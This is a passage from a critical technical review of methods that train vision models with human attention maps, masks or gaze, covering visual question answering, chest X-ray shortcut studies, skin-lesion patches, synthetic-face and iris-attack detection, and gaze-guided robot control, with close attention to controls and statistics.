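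The alignment objective alone raised accuracy on the shifted test from 36.8% to 41.6%. But better agreement between maps doesn't explain the success of the full method, VisFIS. The rank correlation between the model's map and the human one was lower with VisFIS (0.23) than with labels only (0.29). Across all the CLEVR-XAI models, the correlation between average agreement with people and accuracy was 0.14, which is within the margin of error of zero.

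The individual answers showed a clearer pattern. Ying and colleagues sorted about four million predictions by the faithfulness of their explanations, which they measured by hiding or keeping the highest-scoring regions and recording the change in the model's confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% where the map agreed least with people to about 90% where it agreed most. Among unfaithful ones, the chance barely changed with agreement. This correlation doesn't prove that improving a faithful map would correct an answer, but it may explain why comparing maps without checking their faithfulness reveals so little about accuracy.

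They also tested whether measures of good reasoning predict accuracy under distribution shift. These measures included accuracy with only the important regions visible and how stable answers were when unimportant regions changed. Ordinary test accuracy alone correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on the shifted test, and adding the measures didn't improve the prediction.

### Wrong cues and lenient tests

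Another reply is that errors in the model's input kept the human maps from being tested fairly. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that UpDn depends on an object detector, which misses some objects and misnames others. In their GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions had everything needed to answer them in the detected regions. The usual procedure also counts a region as relevant if it overlaps enough with the marked area, regardless of what the detector identified there. This gave 5.4 relevant regions per question, compared with 2.6 when the content also had to match.

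They therefore corrected the missing and misnamed objects in the training data and matched regions by content as well as location. The table shows accuracy on questions from the shifted GQA test for which the detector had found everything needed.

| Method | Usual training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Attention supervision | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
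| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

The corrections alone added 6.6 points. The four methods then added another 1.6 to 6.3 points, whereas two of them had lowered accuracy with the usual data. When Reich and Schultz kept the corrected objects but matched regions by location only, VisFIS scored 66.4%, 2.4 points lower. This partial control changed only the accuracy of the cues, so the drop indicates that their content mattered.

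The benefit was inconsistent on VQA-HAT, where questions often require common sense and pictures have less detailed annotations. The corrections also require a list of the objects in each training picture, so they are more useful for analysing the methods than for building better models.

High accuracy on VQA-CPv2 also doesn't show that a model uses the right part of the picture. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) measured how often a correct answer relied on the relevant objects. On the VQA-CPv2 test questions with human maps, UpDn answered 14% correctly while relying on these objects and 36% correctly without relying on them. A method can therefore improve a model's use of the right part of the picture without improving its score.

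Their stricter test, GQA-AUG, keeps each question but changes the relevant object in the model's input. The correct answer might change from "cat" to "dog" or "bird", so guessing from the question rarely works. UpDn's accuracy on these altered inputs was only 16.3%, and 3.7% of all its answers were correct without relying on the relevant objects. Training on corrected object descriptions, with no explanation penalty, raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

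### Controls in multimodal language models

Large language models that accept images now also train on boxes around relevant objects. *SpatialCORE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward for locating these objects, with reference boxes generated by another model. As a check, the study corrupted 40% of the valid boxes and repeated the training. Accuracy was 46.7%, 1.8 points lower than with the original boxes but 2.8 points above the model's accuracy before this training.

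Corrupting 40% of the boxes removed about 39% of the 4.6-point gain, as one would expect if the gain came entirely from correct boxes. But testing one level of corruption isn't enough to establish this, especially since misleading boxes may lower accuracy themselves. The starting model had also received no extra training, so part of the gain could come from the reinforcement learning itself rather than the boxes. Corrupting every box would be a more direct test.

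Other studies test the boxes as input to a model. *Perceive-to-Reason* (2026) found that random boxes lowered accuracy. In *VLM-R3* (2025), accuracy on science questions was 54.1% when 40% of the boxes were accurate and 87.9% when 90% were. These results show that the models use the boxes they receive, but not whether training on correct boxes works better than training on random ones.

### What a random-map control can prove

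A random-map control keeps the network, the loss and the amount of training the same and changes only what the maps mark. If accuracy rises just as much, as it did for HINT and SCR on VQA-CPv2, the gain didn't come from what people marked. This conclusion applies only to the method and data tested. Another method, VisFIS, can benefit from human maps on a similar task.

If human maps do better than the control maps, their content matters, but the reason depends on the kind of control. Random scores lack the smooth shapes of human maps and their bias towards the middle of the picture. Giving each picture the map of another, as Knights did, preserves both, so any remaining advantage must come from information about what matters in that particular picture. Some robotics studies perturb recorded gaze for a similar purpose. Meaningless maps can also make a network worse, so the comparison should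 include a network trained without a penalty.

The GALA and harmonizer experiments and Rao and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs lack such a control, so some of their accuracy gains could come from the penalty itself.

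## Chest X-rays, where better maps did not predict better accuracy

Among the visual question answering models that Ying and colleagues trained, agreement with human maps hardly predicted accuracy. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues had already reported a similar result for chest X-rays in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019; presented at a conference in 2021). Earlier researchers had seen the attribution maps of X-ray models highlight a shoulder instead of a lung or heart, and took this as a sign that the models would fail at other hospitals. If they were right, moving the map onto the relevant anatomy should make a model more reliable. Viviano and colleagues trained networks to ignore everything outside a mask, then measured both the maps and the accuracy under a distribution shift.

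### Two tasks in which the shortcut reverses

The first task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the training set, 90% of the patients with the disease came from PadChest, while in the test set 90% came from the NIH. In each set, half the patients were sick and half the X-rays came from each site, so a network could do well in training by recognising the site. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the camera view, which depends on whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. One view supplied 90% of the pneumonia cases in training, and the other supplied 90% in the test.

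The heart task had 5,542 X-rays for training and 2,770 for testing, and the pneumonia task had 2,696 and 1,348. Each task also had a control version, in which disease was unrelated to site or view.

Experts had drawn boxes around the affected areas in the pneumonia X-rays. For the heart task, Viviano and colleagues used a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, where they had seen differences between the sites. They used these masks only in training and tested the networks on complete X-rays. All the networks were ResNet-18s, which are smaller than ResNet-50, and each result is an average over ten runs with different random starting points (seeds). They chose the penalty weight λ and the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, using validation X-rays in which the shortcut was already reversed. Developers who don't know how their test data will differ don't have such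 X-rays.

The measure of map quality was again intersection over union (IoU). Viviano and colleagues smoothed the input gradient and highlighted its strongest pixels, choosing the same number of pixels as the mask contained. The score depends on the mask's size. Pixels highlighted at random would score about 0.33 if the mask covered half the picture, but about 0.05 if it covered a tenth.

### Five uses of the same masks

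Two of the five treatments were explanation penalties on the input gradient outside the mask. One was the RRR loss. The other came from Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, and applies to the difference between the scores for sick and healthy:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\left\|\frac{\partial|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\,(1-M)\right\|_2$$

If brightening a background pixel raises both class scores equally, their difference stays the same and GradMask adds no penalty. The idea is that a pixel can be a shortcut only if changing it helps separate the two classes.

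Simpson and colleagues tested GradMask on four kinds of medical scan, with 20 seeds for each. The area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for the liver, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for the heart, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. These tests used only 64 or 128 training scans, the sizes at which an improvement had first appeared. Most of the differences were no larger than the variation between seeds.

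Two more treatments compared the network's response to each complete X-ray with its response to a masked copy. To mask a picture, Viviano and colleagues shuffled the pixels outside the mask, which destroys shapes but keeps the same brightness values. ActDiff, their new method, penalises the distance between the two sets of internal activations:

$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\big\|_2$$

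Here $o$ is the activity of a layer near the end of the network. A network that recognises a shoulder produces different activations once the shoulder is scrambled, so it is penalised. ActDiff doesn't use an attribution map. The adversarial version has the same aim but adds a second network, which learns to distinguish activations produced by masked pictures from those produced by complete ones, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable.

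The fifth treatment had no extra loss term. The network trained on masked pictures alone and then had to classify complete ones.

### Counting crosses

Viviano and colleagues first tried the treatments on artificial pictures containing either one cross or two, in any position. Each of the 500 training pictures also had a small box that gave away the answer. The box was in the bottom right corner for two crosses and the bottom left for one. The test pictures reversed this rule.

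The network trained on labels alone quickly learned to use the box, and its AUC on new pictures fell to 0, meaning it ranked every pair of pictures in the wrong order. Training on masked pictures solved the problem, as did ActDiff and, with more difficulty, the adversarial version. GradMask and RRR trained unstably and never reached the best performance, but they stopped the network from relying entirely on the box.

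Across all the runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also had higher AUCs. The network trained on masked pictures was a partial exception, because it classified well but its average map did not move away from the box, unlike the maps of the four penalised networks. This is possibly because its training pictures never showed the box intact, so training did nothing to keep its gradient small there.

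### Accuracy and overlap come apart

The table gives the results on X-rays. The overlaps use input gradients and come from the versions with a reversed shortcut.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Heart: AUC, no shortcut | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked pictures | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
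| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

On the heart task, training on masked pictures gave the highest AUC but slightly lower overlap than training on labels only. ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures. On the pneumonia task, the untreated network did much worse than guessing because it still relied on the view. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The paper's text describes the change in overlap as a minor increase, but its table shows a fall with all three attribution methods. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing.

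Across the six rows, the correlation between AUC and overlap is 0.40 on the heart task and −0.21 on the pneumonia task. Six points are too few to distinguish either figure from zero, but Viviano and colleagues also plotted every seed separately and did not find the positive relation they had seen with the crosses. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) reports a similar result for ordinary photographs. Its altered training pictures improved both accuracy and maps, but attribution on the relevant features correlated only weakly with good generalisation.

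When the data contained no shortcut, no training method clearly raised accuracy. On the heart task, GradMask improved the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.94. This fits the two-cue arithmetic, in which ignoring the background helps only if the background is misleading.

### A shortcut may have no location

Viviano and colleagues conclude that poor generalisation may not always come from a particular part of the image. For example, one hospital's scanner might give every X-ray a higher contrast, or its software might leave a slightly different texture in the lungs. A network could pick up either cue inside the mask, so its map would look correct even though it was still recognising the hospital. Simpson and colleagues had already named both visible objects, such as equipment, and signal variations from different scanner settings as possible shortcuts, but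 a mask can exclude only the objects.

The X-rays offer some support for this explanation. When disease was correlated with the view, the average pictures of sick and healthy patients differed across the lungs as well as at the shoulders and torso, so a network could recognise the view from the lungs alone. Viviano and colleagues also point out that filters learned inside the mask may respond to similar features outside it, since nothing restricts the network to that region at test time. Shuffling also wouldn't remove a difference in overall brightness, because the masked copy keeps the same pixel values.

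An experiment by Rieger and colleagues shows how much the location of a shortcut can matter. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are inverted in the test images. The colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask can separate them. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over 30 runs, for ColorMNIST and for Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut is a grey square in a corner.

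| Training | Decoy MNIST | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| RRR | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected gradients | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| CDEP | 97.2% | 31.0% |

Expected gradients is another attribution-based penalty. CDEP is Rieger and colleagues' own penalty, which splits each class score in two. On ColorMNIST, they used it to penalise the contribution of single pixels, because a single pixel can carry colour but not shape. This reached 31.0% accuracy, the only result better than guessing. It required knowing what kind of cue was misleading, rather than where the cue was.

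The X-ray study has no equivalent experiment. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change only the suspected cue and see whether the diagnosis changes. The generated X-rays mentioned earlier, which show the same patient from another view, are an example of such a change.

### Were the maps, the masks or the training to blame?

The maps may have been too poor to show what the networks used. Viviano and colleagues repeated their measurements with integrated gradients and with occlusion, which doesn't depend on gradients, and overlap was still only weakly related to AUC. But all the overlaps on the pneumonia task were low, between 0.02 and 0.17. If the boxes covered around a tenth of the picture, many of these scores were close to what random pixels would give, and so couldn't track accuracy.

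Later studies also give reason to doubt the usual maps. For medical images, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) concluded, in the words of their title, that *Deep learning saliency maps do not accurately highlight diagnostically relevant regions*. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that demonstrably relied on a planted cue, then tested whether three types of explanation would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know what to look for. They warn that such explanations may not reveal it.

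One way around this problem is a network that bases its decision on the map. In *Attri-Net*, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to produce, for each disease, a map of the changes that would make an X-ray look free of it. A simple linear classifier then uses only this map. Sun and colleagues added the Energy loss of Rao and colleagues to keep the map inside the diseased area. Most X-rays had no box of their own, so Sun and colleagues often used one mask per disease, made by merging other patients' boxes. The table shows the effect of guidance on three data sets, with test X-rays from the same collections as the training ones.

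| Data set and mask | Attribution on the disease | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, merged | 20.7% → 40.0% | 0.873 → 0.848 |
| ChestX-ray8, merged | 15.8% → 32.7% | 0.779 → 0.774 |
| VinDr-CXR, merged | 7.5% → 15.6% | 0.789 → 0.773 |
| VinDr-CXR, own boxes | 7.5% → 20.4% | 0.789 → 0.782 |

The maps improved greatly, but the AUC fell slightly in every row. Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided network had used features unrelated to the disease, which would help as long as the test X-rays shared them. Poor attribution methods are a less likely explanation here but still a possible one, because the generator takes the whole X-ray as input and could use something at the shoulder while drawing the evidence on the heart.

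The same limit applies to their test with a planted text tag, which they added to half of the X-rays with an enlarged heart. Guidance reduced the share of the tag covered by the strongest pixels of the average map from 74.7% to 0.2%. This shows that the map changed, but testing whether the diagnosis still depended on the tag would require adding it to healthy X-rays and counting the changed answers.

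Coarse masks may be a problem on the heart task, where a circle around the middle of the chest includes much besides the heart. A network could increase its overlap with the circle by using the wrong part of the lungs. On the pneumonia task the masks were boxes drawn by experts, yet overlap was no more strongly related to accuracy. Healthy X-rays have no boxes, so if masking scrambled those X-rays completely, an intact rectangle would have revealed the label during training. This would explain why the network trained on masked pneumonia X-rays scored exactly 0.50 on complete ones when there was no shortcut to avoid.

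I find unstable training the most serious of these problems, because some of the gains in the table may have little to do with the masks. Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for ActDiff's settings with a wider range of λ. On the pneumonia task with the reversed shortcut, the search chose a λ of about $10^{-12}$, and the AUC was 0.71, higher than with the original λ of 1.6. They suspect the penalty is powerful even at tiny weights because the masks are small, but a penalty multiplied by a trillionth is practically absent. The ActDiff network had also trained with steps nearly 600 times smaller than those of the labels-only network, which had an AUC of 0.20.

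Another of their checks supports this. They gave the validation X-rays the same link between disease and view as the training ones, set λ to 1, and kept the other settings. ActDiff's AUC on the pneumonia task fell from 0.68 to 0.33. Its λ had barely changed, so the drop probably came from losing the reversed validation X-rays, which had helped stop training before the network relied too much on the view. No training method scored above 0.43 on pneumonia. On the heart task, training on masked pictures still reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for labels only.

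The RRR rows in the main table are also hard to interpret. On both X-ray tasks with a reversed shortcut, the search selected the smallest λ in its range, 0.0001, so the experiment hardly tested the RRR loss. GradMask is a fairer comparison because its learning rate was close to the labels-only network's on both tasks. With GradMask, AUC and overlap both rose on the heart task (AUC from 0.70 to 0.74, overlap from 0.40 to 0.57) and on the pneumonia task (AUC from 0.20 to 0.49, overlap from 0.10 to 0.17). But the network trained on masked heart X-rays, which also had a similar learning rate, gained 7 points of AUC without any gain in overlap.

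The study therefore gives good reason not to judge a medical network by how sensible its map looks. It is much weaker evidence that better maps failed to predict accuracy because the cue had no location, since differences in training could produce the same scatter. Viviano and colleagues caution that they tested only small data sets with large shifts.

### Coloured patches on skin pictures

The patches in the skin-cancer archive are sticking plasters that differ in colour from the rest of the picture. They are a shortcut with a clear location, which the X-ray shortcuts may have lacked. When Rieger and colleagues used the RRR loss on the patches, AUC on patch-free pictures fell, as already described. Their own method, CDEP, did better.

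Software found the patches without human marking. It divided each picture into areas of similar colour and picked out those that differed strongly from a typical Caucasian skin tone, so the method might need changes for darker skin. CDEP then pushed the contribution of these areas towards zero. It calculates these contributions in the forward pass, so training needs no second derivatives and little extra memory. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 pictures, of which 2,282 showed cancers, and retrained only the final layers of a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet.

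Over three runs, the CDEP penalty raised average AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 on patch-free pictures and from 0.93 to 0.94 on all test pictures. It also raised the F1 score on patch-free pictures from 0.56 to 0.61. Training without the penalty, but with every patched picture removed from the training set, gave an AUC of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.59. More than half of the F1 improvement was therefore possible without the penalty, though this meant discarding about half of the benign training pictures. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) later reported much higher AUCs for CDEP, 0.95 without patches and 0.97 overall, so the details of training evidently affect AUC more than the penalty, which added 0.02.

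Example Grad-CAM maps showed less attribution on the patches after CDEP training, so both the maps and the accuracy improved here. But this test could hardly have shown a large gain. If none of the test images has a patch, a network that looks for patches gets the same signal from every image, so the shortcut can't rank them wrongly. It could only have lowered accuracy by keeping the network from learning enough about the lesions. In the X-ray tasks, the shortcut pointed to the wrong diagnosis at test time, and avoiding it improved accuracy much more. A skin test of similar difficulty would include cancers with patches beside them.

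### Expert masks and radiologists' gaze

Medical researchers have continued to train on experts' markings. In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on 3,025 X-rays and tested it on 553 from the same data set. Three radiologists had verified the disease outlines on these X-rays. The model produces an attention map for each of the four conditions it looks for. One penalty pulls each map towards the verified outline. A second, which needs no outlines, penalises similarity between the maps for different diseases.

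| Training, average of five runs | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88.1% | 68.2% |
| Experts' outlines | 88.4% | 66.9% |
| Maps pushed apart | 89.3% | 67.6% |
| Both penalties | 89.3% | 69.4% |

The outlines alone added 0.3 points of AUC and lowered F1 by 1.3 points. The penalty that used no human input produced the full gain in AUC by itself. The combination had the best F1, but F1 varied by about 2 points between runs. Shu and colleagues think close agreement with experts can reduce accuracy. Their tests, like those of Sun and colleagues, measured only in-distribution accuracy, so they would not have detected any benefit at another hospital.

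Gaze could replace outlines, since radiologists look at every X-ray anyway, but it is a less exact record of what matters. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), which used gaze to pretrain a vision-language model called GazeX, five radiologists each read the same 41 chest X-rays. They spent most of their time on the central areas that contain the lungs and heart, but their gaze paths agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically.

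*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, October 2026) compared the gaze of one reader with that of several. Five radiologists and three trainees had read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times each. For every reading, the researchers blacked out the parts the reader had not looked at. They trained networks on these pictures to grade lung disease on a four-step scale, then froze everything except the final classification layer, which they retrained on complete X-rays. This method is closer to Viviano and colleagues' training on masked pictures than to an explanation penalty.

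The main evaluation used 2,897 other X-rays from one hospital group. Across seven architectures and ten seeds, training with one reader's gaze raised F1 by 1.9 points on average, which was not statistically significant. Training with the gaze of panels of three to eight readers raised it by 5.3 to 7.5 points. The gain came from the convolutional networks, four of which improved by 10 to 15 points with all eight readers. Of the two transformers, Swin did not change and ViT got worse on all seven measures.

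Kittisut and colleagues also tested the networks, without retraining, on two outside collections labeled only as normal or abnormal. On 6,054 studies from the first collection, every panel raised AUC, by 1.9 to 4.2 points. On 1,938 X-rays from the second, no panel made a significant difference, and single readers lowered AUC by 1.4 points on average.

More readers also meant more training pictures, about 700 for one reader and 5,685 for eight. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the value of different experts from the value of a larger training set. Pooling also uncovered more of the chest. One reader's gaze left about 21% of an X-ray visible, while all eight readers together covered 45% across the training pictures.

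## Human attention when training data are scarce, in face forensics and robot control

Unlike GazeRIB, *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021) compared using human maps with using extra data. The researchers trained networks to detect computer-generated faces, either with human importance maps or with seven times as many labelled pictures and no maps. Training data are also hard to collect in robotics, where a person has to steer the robot through every demonstration. Two studies from 2026 try to get more out of each demonstration by using human gaze.

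### Marking what gives a fake face away

Boyd and colleagues recruited 363 people through Mechanical Turk and showed them pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic. They alternated between asking which face was real and which was synthetic. Participants then highlighted the regions that supported their answer, which could be any size and anywhere in the image. Half of the 1,000 synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The other half came from SREFI, an older method that assembles a face from parts of several photographs.

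Participants answered correctly 69.2% of the time. In an earlier version of the experiment without highlighting, people had done no better than guessing, so having to justify an answer may have made them look more carefully. Boyd and colleagues kept only the markings that came with correct answers, averaged them into one map per face and blurred each map slightly. This produced maps for 919 real and 902 synthetic faces.

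Participants can answer correctly by guessing. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, 38% knew it and 31% guessed correctly, so over 40% of the markings that Boyd and colleagues kept came from people who guessed. ClickMe players, by contrast, knew what they were painting because the game gave them the class name.

The loss compares the human map with the network's class activation map for the correct class:

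$$L=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\big\|s_k^{\text{human}}-s_k^{\text{model}}\big\|^2-\alpha\log p(y_k)\Big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of pictures in a batch, $p(y_k)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, and both maps run from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, the label loss and the explanation penalty count equally. Computing a class activation map takes only a forward pass, so training involves no second derivatives.

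### Seven times as many faces

Boyd and colleagues tested four architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, with ten training runs each. The test set had 100,000 real faces and 100,000 synthetic faces from each of six GANs. The table shows the mean of the published AUCs for the six GANs. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Architecture | Labels only | Labels only, 7 times the data | Human maps |
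|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.515 | 0.600 | 0.647 |
| ResNet50 | 0.544 | 0.588 | 0.622 |
| Inception v3 | 0.581 | 0.567 | 0.709 |
| Xception | 0.703 | 0.580 | 0.744 |

Human maps raised the average AUC in every architecture, and training on seven times as much data without them never raised it as much. The results for individual generators are less uniform. The paper describes all six GANs as withheld from training, but StyleGAN2 had made half of the synthetic faces that people marked. On StyleGAN2 and its close relative StyleGAN2-ADA, the larger data set slightly outperformed the human maps in DenseNet (0.716 against 0.704 on StyleGAN2) and ResNet (0.690 against 0.664). On ProGAN, which the networks hadn't seen, the maps did much better, at 0.702 against 0.601 in DenseNet and 0.785 against 0.575 in Inception. So extra examples helped most with fakes like those in the training data,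 while the maps also helped with other kinds. Neither helped much with StarGANv2, on which no network scored above 0.52.

In Inception and Xception, the extra data lowered the average AUC, so the result doesn't establish that one marked face is worth some fixed number of unmarked ones, such as seven. For these networks, it isn't clear that any amount of the same data would have been enough. The extra faces came from the same sources as the originals and probably taught the networks more about the quirks of those sources. Boyd and colleagues also kept the number of epochs fixed, which meant seven times as many training steps, and chose the best point in training by accuracy on faces from those same sources. A few hundred faces from a third generator might have been a better use of the effort, but they didn't try this.

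Labels weren't really scarce in this experiment either. The validation set alone held 20,000 labelled faces, 11 times as many as the training set.

To find out whether the markings had to come from people, Boyd and colleagues replaced them with masks from a program that outlines facial regions. The masks improved on labels alone, but less than the human maps did in all four architectures. Similarly, in the GALA experiment, boxes did worse than painted maps. Boyd's comparison doesn't show that the markings on each face mattered, however. The faces were all aligned, with eyes, nose and mouth in about the same places, so the average of all the markings might have worked just as well. Shuffling the maps among the faces would have tested this.

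The networks' own maps also changed. Averaged over the test set, the maps of DenseNet and ResNet came to resemble a face, with the eyes, nose and mouth standing out. Inception's maps changed less, becoming only somewhat more concentrated on the face, but its AUC rose about as much as DenseNet's (0.128 against 0.132), so a larger change in the maps did not reliably mean a larger gain in AUC.

### Which markings help

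In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues from the same University of Notre Dame group extended the method to chest X-rays, using doctors' gaze as the maps, and to detecting attacks on iris scanners, such as printed eyes or patterned contact lenses. Models trained only on labels needed 2.4 times as much data to perform as well as models trained with human maps on irises, and 6.1 times as much on X-rays. On faces, they didn't perform as well even with more data.

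They also tuned α and the measure of distance between the maps. The best settings for individual networks gave the human maps 55–75% of the weight on faces, 15–45% on irises and 15–30% on X-rays. None of these ranges includes the equal weighting used in 2021.

In several experiments described earlier, Heo and colleagues, and Dembinsky and colleagues, got more out of human masks by altering the training pictures than by adding a penalty. Boyd and colleagues found the penalty better. They altered their pictures with a method from *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021), which blurs whatever people didn't mark. Unlike swapped backgrounds and worst-case changes, blurring never shows the network that an unmarked cue can be wrong, because it removes detail without putting anything misleading in its place.

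Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, asked which kind of human map works best on irises. They used pictures of 198 real irises and 567 attacks or abnormal eyes of seven types. For each type, they trained a DenseNet-121 on the other six and tested it on the one left out, with 12 runs. The table gives the share of attacks the detector missed, averaged over the seven types, at the threshold where it wrongly rejected 1% of real eyes.

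| Training | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 77.8% |
| Automatic iris masks | 78.9% |
| Hand markings, three versions | 78.9–80.3% |
| Gaze, four versions | 67.1–69.5% |
| Nine classifiers on large pretrained models, no maps | 76.7–94.9% |

Hand markings didn't help on average, while every version of the gaze maps did. Gaze maps are more spread out than markings, which could have explained this, so Dowling and colleagues blurred the markings to match, but it made no real difference. For the gaze maps, neither discarding stray glances nor using only the first impression of each eye improved the results on its own, but doing both gave the best result.

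The gaze maps and hand markings came from separate studies with different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking versus marking. The average also hides large differences. The best gaze maps cut the share of missed printouts from 55.4% to 19.2%, but raised it from 23.4% to 39.4% for printouts of eyes with patterned lenses. The failure of hand markings doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 result, since Dowling and colleagues measured errors at one strict threshold rather than over all thresholds. But it means a gain in AUC may be of little use to someone who has to run a scanner.

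Dowling and colleagues attribute the difference to how people produce the maps. Gaze is a nearly involuntary signal of what the eye takes in, whereas people make markings consciously, afterwards, with a mouse. A person may glance at a faint texture that influences the answer and then mark something easier to name. Gaze can therefore include details that people wouldn't think to mention, along with distractions and small eye movements unrelated to the decision, so it isn't an explanation in the usual sense.

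### The map of the other class

A detector with two classes computes a class activation map for each, and its answer depends on the difference between the maps. CYBORG penalises only the map for the correct class. Suppose each map has two locations, one on the face and one at the edge of the picture. The map for the correct class is (4, 0), which looks perfect because only the face is active. The map for the wrong class is (4, −2). The face adds 4 to both scores, so only the edge affects which class the detector chooses.

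In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) therefore applied the penalty to the difference between the maps. They first trained networks whose maps falsely highlighted the picture's edges, as Heo, Joo and Moon had done. In the examples they show, the difference map still highlighted plausible features such as the area around the eyes. With human markings as the target, penalising the difference raised AUC on the 2021 face data from 0.602 to 0.651. It didn't help on irises or chest X-rays.

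Even the gain on faces is uncertain. The 0.602 score comes from a DenseNet-121 trained with essentially the original CYBORG loss, for which the 2021 figures average 0.647. Different training settings therefore changed the old method's score by almost as much as the new method improved on it.

The six GANs in this test were still those of 2021. Newer generators work differently, and these studies don't show whether human maps would help to detect the faces they produce. Detection without such maps remains hard. A detector in *Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning* (2026) reached only 64.9% accuracy on faces from FLUX.2, a recent generator not used in its training. That study also starts from a small labelled set, of 2,000 pictures, but uses the detector's uncertainty to choose which others to label. Nobody seems to have tested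 whether an annotator's time is better used labelling such pictures or marking regions. The Notre Dame group has meanwhile moved towards general models, and *Generalist Multimodal LLMs Gain Biometric Expertise via Human Salience* (2026) applies human maps to language models that accept images.

### From a glance to a target over patches

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. It receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and returns the next few movements. Developers train it to imitate demonstrations in which a person steers the robot by remote control. The recorded movements don't show which object the person was looking at, but recording the person's gaze can add this information without any extra work for them.

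Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks by 20 people. The operators watched the robot's camera picture on a screen with an eye tracker that took 300 readings a second. To turn these readings into a training target, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Place a soft spot on the picture wherever the operator looked, and combine the spots over a short time.
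2. Transfer the gaze to the robot's other cameras, since the operator saw only one view at a time. This uses depth measurements and matching details in the two pictures.
3. Add up the heat map within each of the patches into which the model divides a picture, and scale the totals to sum to 1.
4. Compare this distribution $G$ with $S$, the attention that the instruction gives to each patch in the last layer that combines language and vision.

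The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda\sum_j G_j\log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

Suppose a picture has four patches and the operator's gaze was split 0.7 and 0.3 between the first two. If the model spreads its attention evenly over all four, the divergence is 0.78. Attention of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 gives 0.11. If the model puts 0.97 on the first patch and 0.01 on each of the others, the divergence is 0.79, about the same as for even attention, because the second patch gets almost nothing. The penalty is high mainly when the model gives too little attention to places where the person looked. Attention elsewhere increases the penalty only because it leaves less for those places.

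The transfer between cameras succeeded for only 71% of targets in the right wrist camera and 79% in the left. When it fails, the method assumes that the person looked at the middle of the picture, so many of the "human" targets aren't based on where the person looked.

### Success rates and the number of trials

Pani and colleagues compared policies trained with and without gaze on 18 real tasks, with 100 attempts per task for each policy. Gaze raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%. The 95% confidence intervals, based on 1,800 attempts per condition, are 45.8–50.4% without gaze and 56.3–60.8% with it, so chance variation between attempts can't explain the difference.

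The results for single tasks are less certain. Near a success rate of 50%, a gain has to reach about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance with 100 attempts, and most gains were smaller. Still, gaze improved success in all 18 tasks, by 3 to 25 points. A larger gap in the evidence is that the confidence intervals cover variation between attempts, not between training runs. Policies trained identically from different random starting points can also differ, and more attempts with the same policies wouldn't show by how much.

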